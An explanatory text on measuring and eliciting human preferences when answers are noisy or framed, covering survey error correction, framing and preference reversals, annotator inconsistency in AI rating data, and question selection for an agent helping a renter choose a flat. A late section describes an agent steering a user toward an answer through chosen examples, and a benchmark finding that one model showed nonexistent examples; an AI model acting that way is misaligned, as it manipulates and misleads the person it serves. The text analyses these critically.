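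Correcting for error can even reverse a comparison between groups. Say that 60% of younger renters and 62% of older ones choose the near flat, with error rates of 20% and 5%. The corrected shares are 67% and 63%, so more of the younger renters prefer it. Clayton and colleagues found that the correction reversed about 5% of the group differences in the eight studies. In one, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats seemed more opposed.

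### What the correction assumes

The formula assumes that a person's two errors are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, agreement goes up and the estimated error rate is too low. The same happens if something pushes both answers in the same direction. In the extreme case, such as Ana's false limit of €950, the estimated error rate is zero.

The correction to the shares also assumes that people who prefer the near flat err as often as people who prefer the far one. This assumption fails if, for example, people are embarrassed to admit to one of the two preferences. Clayton and colleagues mention this possibility but say they found no evidence of it in their data.

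They tested more thoroughly whether reliability depends on what the options are. In one experiment, people chose between news articles in 48 possible pairings, and the researchers measured agreement for each pairing in two separate samples. The pairings with low agreement in one sample were mostly different from those with low agreement in the other (the correlation was 0.23, which could be due to chance). When the researchers grouped people by personal characteristics instead, the correlation between samples was 0.85. Younger, non-white and male respondents were often less consistent, so the researchers advise estimating a separate error rate for each group being compared.

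Another problem is that the formula underestimates the average error rate when some people err more often than others. Suppose half the respondents never err and the other half toss a coin. Overall agreement is 75%, which the formula turns into an error rate of 14.6%, but the true average is 25%. Correcting an observed share of 60% for errors should then give 70%, but using 14.6% gives 64%. Provided nobody does worse than chance, the formula gives the lowest average error rate that fits the agreement, so 14.6% is best treated as a minimum for a mixed group.

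People contradict themselves less often on simpler questions. When Clayton and colleagues asked the same people twice, a week apart, agreement was 79.5% on choices between candidates and 87% to 97% on ordinary questions about party and policy. The formula gives error rates of about 12% for the choices and 1% to 7% for the ordinary questions. But simpler questions can also reveal less. Ana would say every time that she wants a shorter commute, but that wouldn't tell the agent how much she would pay for one.

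The estimate is also very imprecise for a single person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If Ana gave matching answers to 15 out of 20 repeated questions, her error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 38%. Few people would put up with 20 repeats to find a flat. An agent would do better to start from the error rate typical for questions of that kind and adjust it gradually as Ana answers.

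Even a precise error rate would leave β unknown. An error rate of 14.6% means that β times the difference in value between the two flats is about 1.8. Ana could produce that rate by answering carelessly about flats she values very differently or carefully about flats she values almost the same.

### Contradictions without a slip

Jenke and King argue that many contradictions aren't mistakes in reading or answering. Across 53 surveys, they found that an average of 23% of people contradicted themselves on a repeated question. In data from a 1948 election study, between 11% and 33% did so when reporting their vote choice. When they rewrote four questions from a US election survey to follow current best practice, it made no clear difference to how often people contradicted themselves.

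They then told people which option was probably better. In the first experiment, respondents voted for four offices. They read that there was a three in four chance that candidate A was better for them and the country, and a one in four chance that candidate B was. They knew nothing else about the candidates. Picking A all four times gave the best chance of being right, but 45% of people mixed the two. Jenke and King ran eight versions of the experiment, including some where B was more likely to be better and some where respondents first had to answer questions about the instructions. Between 45% and 66% of people mixed their choices, with an average of 50.5%.

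Their preferred explanation is *probability matching*, in which a person's chance of choosing an option is about equal to their confidence that it is the better one. Someone who is 75% sure of A picks A three times out of four. They end up with the better candidate 62.5% of the time, instead of the 75% they would get by always picking A, and they contradict themselves on 37.5% of repeated questions.

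A voter who gives B one office in four may be spreading the risk on purpose, and would do the same tomorrow, so these results don't show that half of all people would change their answer if asked again. One of the eight versions even encouraged this by letting people divide ten votes between the candidates in a single election. But the experiments do suggest that not every contradiction is a slip. If Ana is 75% sure that she would be happier in the near flat and answers by probability matching, her contradictions reflect her doubt, and asking her to read more carefully won't remove them.

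### Easy and hard choices

Whether people contradict themselves depends heavily on how close the choice is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants faced 60 choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. Across two studies, 19 people in the first and 52 in the second answered enough questions for the analysis.

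In one of the hard cases, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

People chose the same patient at least 99% of the time on the uncontroversial cases. Boerstler and colleagues report that around 10% to 18% of answers changed on the controversial ones, and the averages they list for individual cases range from 10% to 14%. Some people never changed their answer on a controversial case, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six repeated cases.

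These percentages look better than those from the conjoint surveys partly because they measure how often a person departed from their own most frequent answer, rather than how often two of their answers differed. Someone who departs from it 14% of the time gives different answers in about 24% of pairs, which is close to what Clayton and colleagues found.

A likely explanation for the inconsistency is that the choice was close for that person. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, then scored the patients with those weights. On the hard cases, the closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the answers were, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Mis-taps explain little of the inconsistency. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.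 The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much either.

This can be reconciled with the finding that reliability hardly varied between pairs of news articles, because a pair that is a close call for one reader may be easy for another, and averaging over readers hides this. A constant error rate may therefore be good enough for a survey of thousands. For an agent that serves one person, the Boltzmann model's assumption that close calls produce more errors fits the kidney results better.

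People also took longer over their inconsistent answers, on average 11 to 14 seconds against 9 to 10 for the others. Jenke and King found something that at first looks like the opposite. When they limited people to two seconds per question, about half contradicted themselves, no better than tossing a coin, and with six seconds this fell to 26%. Both results make sense if people need a minimum of time to read the question, and use any more than that mainly when the choice is hard. An agent should give little weight to an answer that arrives faster than Ana could have read the question. If she hesitates for a long time, the two flats are probably worth about the same to her, and then choosing the wrong one costs her little. (The same can't be said of the kidney patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. The person choosing may be indifferent, but the patients are not.)

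Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because fitting a model to so few answers introduces error. Models fitted to an artificial participant who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89% of pairs, so this error could account for more than half of the apparent change within a person.

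### Consistency in ratings of AI systems

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing collections of human ratings. In PRISM, people scored replies from chatbots, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI would be. Neither collection includes planned repeats, so the researchers used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

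Some of these differences may be reasonable, because a different reply can deserve a different score. The two replies were effectively identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. The rate also depends on which pairs are counted, because a wider search of PRISM found 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differed in ways that should affect the score. In one of these four, one request was about how a school records grades and the other was about what personal details it keeps.

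The three remaining pairs are better evidence because the two requests in each pair differed only in wording. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

For PRISM, the researchers narrowed the list to 44 cases in which a person had given different scores to identical replies from the same chatbot. They sorted these cases into four categories. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A *constructed preference* is formed while answering, from whatever comes to mind. A *measurement artefact* comes from confusion about the task or from not reading. The fourth category is for real preferences that haven't yet settled.

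| Category | Cases | Example of one person's scores for the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly response to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's question |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion |

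The researchers sorted the cases by their own reading of each exchange. They classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about it, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up there. The person who gave "Hello" three different scores may just as well have been careless. The researchers acknowledge that different causes can produce identical scores. They also examined only inconsistent answers, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are across all the ratings.

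### Filtering people or modelling their errors

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They compared random panels of five people drawn from the more consistent half of annotators with random panels of five drawn from all annotators.

Their measure of consistency compares the spread of a person's scores on all requests about one theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of the same person's scores, rather than using repeated questions. Someone who gives every privacy request a 90 therefore counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones can count as inconsistent. The more consistent half by this measure rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half,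 but this difference may reflect how finely people distinguish between requests more than how reliable they are.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the counts in the paper's appendix, where 17 verdicts change if only the more consistent half of the voters votes and 11 change if only the less consistent half does. Some verdicts would probably change with any smaller pool of voters, and the comparison doesn't include a random half.

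Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistical models would not solve the problem, even if they gave each person their own error rate and each item its own difficulty, because the four categories need different treatment. For example, non-attitudes should be thrown out, while a measurement artefact calls for a better question. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms is associated with lower harm scores, whereas standard models assume that errors are equally likely to raise or lower a score.

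A richer model could handle much of this by setting β to zero where a person has no opinion, so that those answers carry no weight, and by including a term for how lenient each person is. But these can't be estimated from one rating per item, because a 50 from someone with no opinion looks the same as a considered 50. The model needs answers to repeated and reworded items, which Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend collecting. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items. The two sides therefore want the same data and disagree mainly about how to use it. Nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

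Unlike modelling, filtering can remove people whose views are sincere but unusual. In PluriHarms, it more often removes annotators who see less harm, and some of them may sincerely hold that view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits barely predicted inconsistency on their measure. Clayton and colleagues, who actually repeated questions, found that such traits did predict it, so a strict cut-off in a survey like theirs would remove young and non-white respondents more often. Jenke and King recommend filtering out people who are very preoccupied or answer too fast, but warn that the results then describe only the people who are left, unless researchers compensate for the missing ones in some other way.

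When questions have been repeated, correcting a group's answers is usually better than discarding them. The younger renters with a 20% error rate keep their full weight in the total, and the correction raises their 60% to 67%. However, it also makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 1 − 2*e* magnifies the sampling error by a factor of 1.7 at an error rate of 20% and by 5 at 40%. Correction is impossible at an error rate of 50%, because the answers then contain no information about what people prefer.

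## Wording, order and preferences formed while answering

A person can answer a question the same way every time an agent repeats it, yet give the opposite answer when the agent rewords it. This is a *framing effect*, a change in the answer caused by wording or presentation when the content is the same.

### Two classic experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72%. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first, and that under the second there was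 a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme.

Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. On this account, saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, and losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600.

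Another of their problems is closer to Ana's because it involves trading time for money. People imagined buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, then being told that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sold the calculator for $5 less. 68% said they would make the trip when the calculator cost $15, but only 29% when it cost $125. How much Ana will pay for a shorter commute may similarly depend on whether the agent compares the extra €150 with her rent or her salary.

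How a person has to respond can matter as much as the wording of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students picked a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price they would accept for each bet.

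The students chose the safe bet about half the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Choosing one bet but later asking more money for the other is a *preference reversal*, and 127 of the 173 students made one every time they chose the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random slips could explain this. Suppose that the safe bet is the true preference in a share *p* of cases, and that slips are independent, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Four combinations of answers are possible:

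| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | *a* = 8.5% | *b* = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | *c* = 3.1% | *d* = 45.9% |

Both error rates then cancel out of the following expression:

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

These figures put *p*(1 − *p*) at about 0.29, but it can never be more than 0.25, so no pair of error rates fits. The nearest possible value, *p* = ½, would make *b* and *c* equal, but the gap between 42.5% and 3.1% is far too large to be chance. Two more experiments gave the same result, including one in which 14 students played for real money after long, careful instructions.

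Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview with one man who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot in all three rounds. His prices contradicted his choices, since he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A test-retest check on his choices would have found no errors, because he chose the same bet every time.

### Are there stable preferences underneath?

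*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews research on what causes these reversals. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. They also give that amount more weight because the price is in money too. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like film passes and restaurant dinners instead of money.

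People also give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between options than when they supply a number that makes the options equally good. In a problem about road safety, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and supplied the value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. If Ana cares most about her commute, she may therefore seem to put a higher value on each minute saved when asked "Which flat do you want?" than when asked "At what rent would the two flats be equally good?"

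Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer, at least when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes and jobs. On this view, Ana may not have a value for a minute until someone asks her for one. Simon and colleagues (2008) add that people seem to construct preferences for the decision at hand, without being bound by them later.

Other researchers think stable preferences exist but people report them badly. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discuss the interpretation that preference anomalies are errors in what people state, which would leave the standard theory of preference intact. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, develop a theory in which people must discover their preferences through experience. Simonson (2007),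 in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that preference construction often matters but attributes much of the evidence for it to the difficulty of judging a feature in isolation. He argues that inherent preferences have the most influence when people experience the item itself.

Both accounts predict framing effects, so finding another one can't settle this dispute. A better test is whether the effects disappear with experience. According to Slovic's review, preference reversals persisted when stakes were higher and when people could say they were indifferent. They disappeared in two studies that used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This fits the idea that people discover their preferences, but the penalties could also have taught people to give consistent answers without teaching them what they liked.

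To tell these apart, researchers would have to start people off with different questions, see whether experience leads them to the same preference, and check whether that preference predicts their later satisfaction. Satisfaction is still an imperfect test. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, points out that context can influence the experience as well as the prediction. It also points out that stable preferences are compatible with construction.

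People probably have some preferences before they are asked and form others while answering. Ana may have a settled dislike of crowded trains but no settled view of how many euros a minute of her time is worth. If she tried the 40-minute journey for a week, the agent would learn more about her dislike of crowded trains than about how she trades time for money.

### How the layout of a task changes what a model learns

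The same effects reach AI systems through the labels people produce for training. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, all with the same tweets and definitions, and collected three labels per tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
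|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels did worst. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on offensive tweets and on the rest, was 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. It did worst even when the test labels came from its own layout, so a mismatch between training and test labels doesn't explain the result. Its predictions also agreed less with those of the other models (0.68 to 0.75) than the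 other models' predictions did with one another (0.86 to 0.90), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

A difference of two or three points in accuracy is small, and for hate speech no layout was clearly worst. The change in the labels matters more. Moving from the first layout to the fourth raised the share of tweets labeled hate speech by a quarter, and a developer who had used only one layout would not have noticed. Kern and colleagues suggest that the layout adds error if each tweet has one correct label, but that if labels from different layouts are equally valid, the layout determines which version of "hate speech" the model learns.

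### Defending a choice one did not make

An agent might try to check an answer by asking for the reasons behind it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much such reasons reveal. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one in each pair. On ten of these trials, participants then saw a reply labelled as their choice and were asked to justify it. On four of the ten, this was the reply they had rejected.

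Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant saw the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

A swap counted as noticed only if the written justification explicitly mentioned it, so the 91% includes people who suspected something but didn't say so. Across the justifications and a final questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swap. Some justifications described the reply the person had originally picked. The swap was hard to spot because the page showed only one reply, with no label linking it to the earlier screen.

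Even so, the experiment shows that a fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that the person holds that preference, or that the stated reason led to the choice. If the agent wrongly tells Ana that she picked the far flat and asks why, she may well say that it's cheaper. To confirm an answer, the agent should show her both flats again with her original choice marked.

The experiment doesn't show that the first choices were unstable. Wu never put the same pair to the same person twice, and someone can have a firm preference between two replies while keeping poor track of which one they clicked. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but those labels came from other people. Ordinary annotation also stores the original click, with nobody swapping it. (Wu's separate experiments corrupt the labels on purpose to see how reward models cope.)

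### What better questions cost

Often the agent can't solve this with neutral wording, because none exists. Kern and colleagues cite the finding that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertising. In Ana's case, "€150 a month" and "€1,800 a year" are equally accurate. The agent can give both figures in one question, though she then has more to read. It can also show her the range of rents and journey times on offer before asking anything, an approach that Carlson and Bond (2006) studied.

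Randomising the order of questions helps a survey more than it helps an agent with one user. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Random order balances such effects across thousands of people. A single user sees only one order, so randomising just makes the direction of their bias unpredictable, unless the agent asks again in the other order.

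Asking the same thing under two framings can reveal the bias, but it doubles the number of questions, and Ana may recognise the second version and repeat her first answer to look consistent.

With a "no preference" option, people don't have to invent an answer. But it also lets them skip a hard question, and the agent can't tell whether someone who uses it is indifferent, uninformed or unwilling to think about the question. The option also wouldn't catch most preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students to rate how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). Those who chose the safe bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't.

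### Past choices in place of stated wishes

An agent could also rely less on what Ana says she wants and more on what she has chosen before. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, received only the choices, while another received only the instructions. Both then predicted the person's choices in 13 new, similar problems.

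An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. An agent given written instructions was right 71% of the time, and one given past choices 74%. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder problems, but two from easy problems brought the agent only to 68%.

The trouble seems to be that people struggle to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, an agent following them was right 73% of the time. Learning from choices produced the more accurate agent for 46% of people, while their own instructions did for 28%, and the rest were tied. People couldn't tell which agent was better for them. When one was more accurate, 56% of people handed their decisions to it, which is not significantly better than chance.

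The comparison favours choices in one respect, because it measured success against other choices of the same kind, so the agent got credit for reproducing any bias that shaped both sets. The advantage of choices was largest among people whose choices most often broke the standard rules of expected utility. Some of them may have described in writing how they would like to choose and then chosen differently. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when wishes and behaviour differ, for example because people overvalue immediate rewards, it may be unclear which shows the true preference.

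Ana's past choices can also be a poor guide to her current preferences. She may have taken her last flat because it was the only one available that month, or because she earned less then.

### Helping people form a preference

Past choices and instructions don't help much with a feature Ana has never thought about. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that agents rely too heavily on clarifying questions, which assume that users already know what they want. They divide product features into three groups. People can state a preference about *search* features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can judge *experience* features, and they need an explanation before they can judge *credence* features, such as the difference between two technical fabrics.

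In one test, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question directly or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The features they needed help with varied from person to person, so an agent can't decide in advance which features need only a question.

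This shows that people who get help will usually write something down, but not that they would write the same thing next week or be happier with the sweater. The researchers also had no comparison group that they simply asked a second time.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which agents recommend clothes, films and books to simulated users. A user can state a preference about a feature only after the agent has raised that feature in the right way. The user then picks one of five recommended items, and the agent succeeds if the choice is the right one. None of the five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded more than 56% of the time in any area. Sonnet succeeded 94% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but 28% when it had to learn them through conversation. All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered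 explanations.

Agents with access to the user's past ratings succeeded less often in all six comparisons in Saracay and colleagues' table, although the paper describes the gains as minimal. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average success rate fell from 36% to 24%. Users had also formed fewer preferences by the end of those conversations, which suggests that the agents did less to draw them out. These results are compatible with Ellis and Huang's, because their agents had to predict choices between two lotteries, while picking one film out of 26,637 needs far more detail than a viewing history supplies.

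Replacing the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones raised GPT-4.1-mini's average from 36% to 46%. Agents can also waste the user's time by showing examples that don't exist, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 47% of conversations.

Each simulated user has a target item from the start, taken from a real person's history, and the conversation only makes the user aware of what that item is like. Despite the paper's title, then, the users don't construct preferences in Slovic's sense. The benchmark measures how well an agent uncovers fixed preferences, and it can't detect an agent that talks people into new ones.

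### When two framings disagree

Suppose Ana's answers to questions about monthly rent imply that a minute is worth €8 to her, while her answers about yearly rent imply €5. At €8, the near flat leaves her €50 a month better off than the far flat, but at €5 it leaves her €25 a month worse off.

If the agent averaged the two figures, it would get €6.50 and take the near flat, which is €12.50 a month better at that value. But averaging is right only if the two wordings distort her answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. The result also depends on which wordings the agent includes. If it added a second question about yearly costs that also implied €5, the average would be €6 and the flats would tie.

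If the agent instead gives each figure a probability of one half, it also prefers the near flat by €12.50 a month on average. Unlike an agent that has settled on €6.50, it can account for the chance that this choice is wrong. Its expected regret is half of €25, or €12.50 a month, so it has a reason to keep looking or asking. For example, a flat at €965 that is 26 minutes from the office would beat the far flat by €47 a month if a minute is worth €8, and by €5 if it is worth €5. Ana would be at most €3 a month worse off than with the best of the three. An agent that used only the average would also pick this flat, but it couldn't tell that the flat is close to the best option under both framings.

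The agent could also show Ana the conflict: "€150 a month is €1,800 a year. You accepted the first and refused the second. Which answer do you stand by?" Suppose one of the figures is correct and she picks the right one 80% of the time. If the agent takes the near flat when she stands by the monthly answer and the far flat when she stands by the yearly one, its expected regret falls from €12.50 to €7.50 a month. If she is right less than two-thirds of the time, the agent should take the near flat whatever she answers, because wrongly rejecting it costs twice as much as wrongly taking it.

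Evidence on how well people resolve such conflicts is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people want their preferences not to depend on framing but often don't know which of their conflicting preferences to give up. Sometimes seeing the combined options resolves the conflict. When people made two related choices separately, 73% picked a combination that was plainly worse than another one available. When a new group of 86 people saw the combinations as wholes, all of them picked the better one. This kind of comparison can't tell Ana whether to think in months or years.

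Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed their preferences, pressing them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the interviewer showed how someone could exploit their answers to keep taking points from them, and two refused to change anything. The interviewer pushed harder the longer a student resisted, so some may have given in without deciding what they preferred.

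For Ana, asking is still the best first step, because it takes only one question and she may have a good reason for her answer, such as a monthly budget. If she can't decide, the agent should keep both figures as possibilities. It could also ask her to imagine living in each flat, since Tversky and Kahneman suggest that "What will I feel then?" can be more useful to ask than "What do I want now?"

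### Where helping becomes steering

If Ana forms her preference during the conversation, whatever the agent does will influence it. Slovic, citing the philosopher Douglas MacLean, describes the same problem for doctors. A doctor who informs a patient also helps to construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean gives no simple rules for this.

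Tversky and Kahneman give an example of steering from a debate about credit cards. Shops wanted to pass the cost of card payments on to customers, and the card industry asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge, because people resent a surcharge more than they mind missing a discount. Neither label was false, but the industry chose its label for the effect on customers' decisions.

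An agent can help Ana by choosing examples and wordings that inform her, but it steers her if it chooses them to get a particular answer, for instance by showing the near flat beside three dismal distant ones. This is true even if the agent believes the near flat would suit her. To check for this, the agent can show her the case for the other flat, or the other framing, before acting on her answer. If her preference reverses, the agent has learned how the presentation affects her answer, but little about which flat she should have.

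Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the monthly wording would get a yes from Ana 95% of the time whether a minute is worth €5 or €8 to her. Her yes is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent should not change its probabilities. If the agent steers her to an answer and then counts it as evidence of what she wants, it misleads itself as well as her.

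## Choosing the next question when answers may be wrong

Even a clear, neutral question wastes Ana's time if no answer to it would change which flat the agent takes. An agent that can ask only a few questions therefore needs a way to score them before asking.

### Information and decisions

Two scores are in common use. *Expected information gain* is the amount by which an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, counted in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to one bit. *Decision value* is the amount by which an answer should improve the final choice, or equivalently reduce expected regret. With θ for what Ana wants, *y* for her answer to question *q*, and *a* for the flat the agent takes,

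$$\text{information gain}(q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid y)\big],$$

$$\text{decision value}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a;\theta) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a;\theta)].$$

Suppose the agent assigns a 10% probability to a minute being worth €4 to Ana, and 45% each to €8 and €12. It can ask whether she would pay €150 a month to save 25 minutes, which separates €4 from the other two values, or whether she would pay €250, which separates €12 from the other two.

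| Question | Information, no errors | Decision value, no errors | Information, 10% errors | Decision value, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €250 for 25 minutes | 0.99 bits | €0 | 0.53 bits | €0 |
| €150 for 25 minutes | 0.47 bits | €5 a month | 0.21 bits | €0 |

The €250 question is twice as informative as the €150 question, but the near flat remains the better choice whatever Ana answers. If she never errs, a no to the €150 question would make the agent switch to the far flat, and the possibility of that switch makes the question worth €5 a month.

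With a 10% error rate, asking the €150 question once also loses its value. A no would raise the probability of €4 only to 50%, and the near flat would still be €25 a month better on average. If the errors are independent, two noes would raise it to 90%, and the agent should switch. Asking twice is therefore worth €3.15 a month, but an agent that looks only one question ahead would never ask it. Planning several questions ahead, as Boutilier's POMDP does, avoids this but takes far more computation, because each yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible answer sequences.

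Information gain is easier to compute, since the agent doesn't need to know which flats are on offer. It also makes sense when the agent will reuse the answers. If it later plans Ana's train journeys, the difference between €8 and €12 may start to matter. For a single decision, decision value is the better target, and Chajewska and colleagues' program already used it. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) object that existing methods mostly try to reduce uncertainty about preferences when they should try to improve the recommendation. They found that even switching the goal from the highest worst-case utility to the lowest worst-case regret changed the best questions.

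### The selection loop

With either score, the agent goes through the same steps:

1. It starts from its current posterior over utility functions.
2. It lists candidate questions.
3. For each candidate, it uses the response model to work out how likely each answer is under each utility function, and averages these figures to get the overall chance of each answer.
4. It works out what its posterior would be after each possible answer, and how much information or decision value that would bring. The average over answers is the question's score.
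5. It asks the question with the highest score.
6. It updates the posterior with Ana's actual answer, then either acts or returns to step 2.

For information gain there is a shortcut, because the formula above also equals

$$H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big].$$

The left-hand term measures how unpredictable Ana's answer is now. The right-hand term measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew exactly what she wanted. This second term is subtracted, so a question scores lower when her answer to it is prone to error. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for someone's favourite ice cream in order to learn their taste in films. The answer is hard to predict but teaches the agent nothing about films. The paper notes that earlier systems that used language models to choose questions usually left out the right-hand term,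 in effect assuming that a person's preferences fix their answers. Leaving it out saves no time, because both terms are calculated from the same probabilities.

### What errors cost

If Ana answers yes-or-no questions with error rate ε, each answer carries at most $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ bits, where $H(\varepsilon)$ is the binary entropy of the error rate. At a 20% error rate, this is 0.28 bits. Separating 16 equally likely possibilities takes 4 bits, so the agent needs at least 4 / 0.28, or about 14 questions on average, compared with four if Ana made no errors.

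| Error rate | Most information per answer | Fewest questions, on average, to separate 16 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 4 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 6 |
| 14.6% | 0.40 bits | 10 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 14 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 34 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 138 |

The 14.6% row matches the typical error rate that Clayton and colleagues' agreement figures imply for choices between two options with many features. These minimums apply when the agent must be nearly certain of its conclusion. If it accepts a 5% chance of settling on the wrong possibility, about 13 questions could be enough at a 20% error rate.

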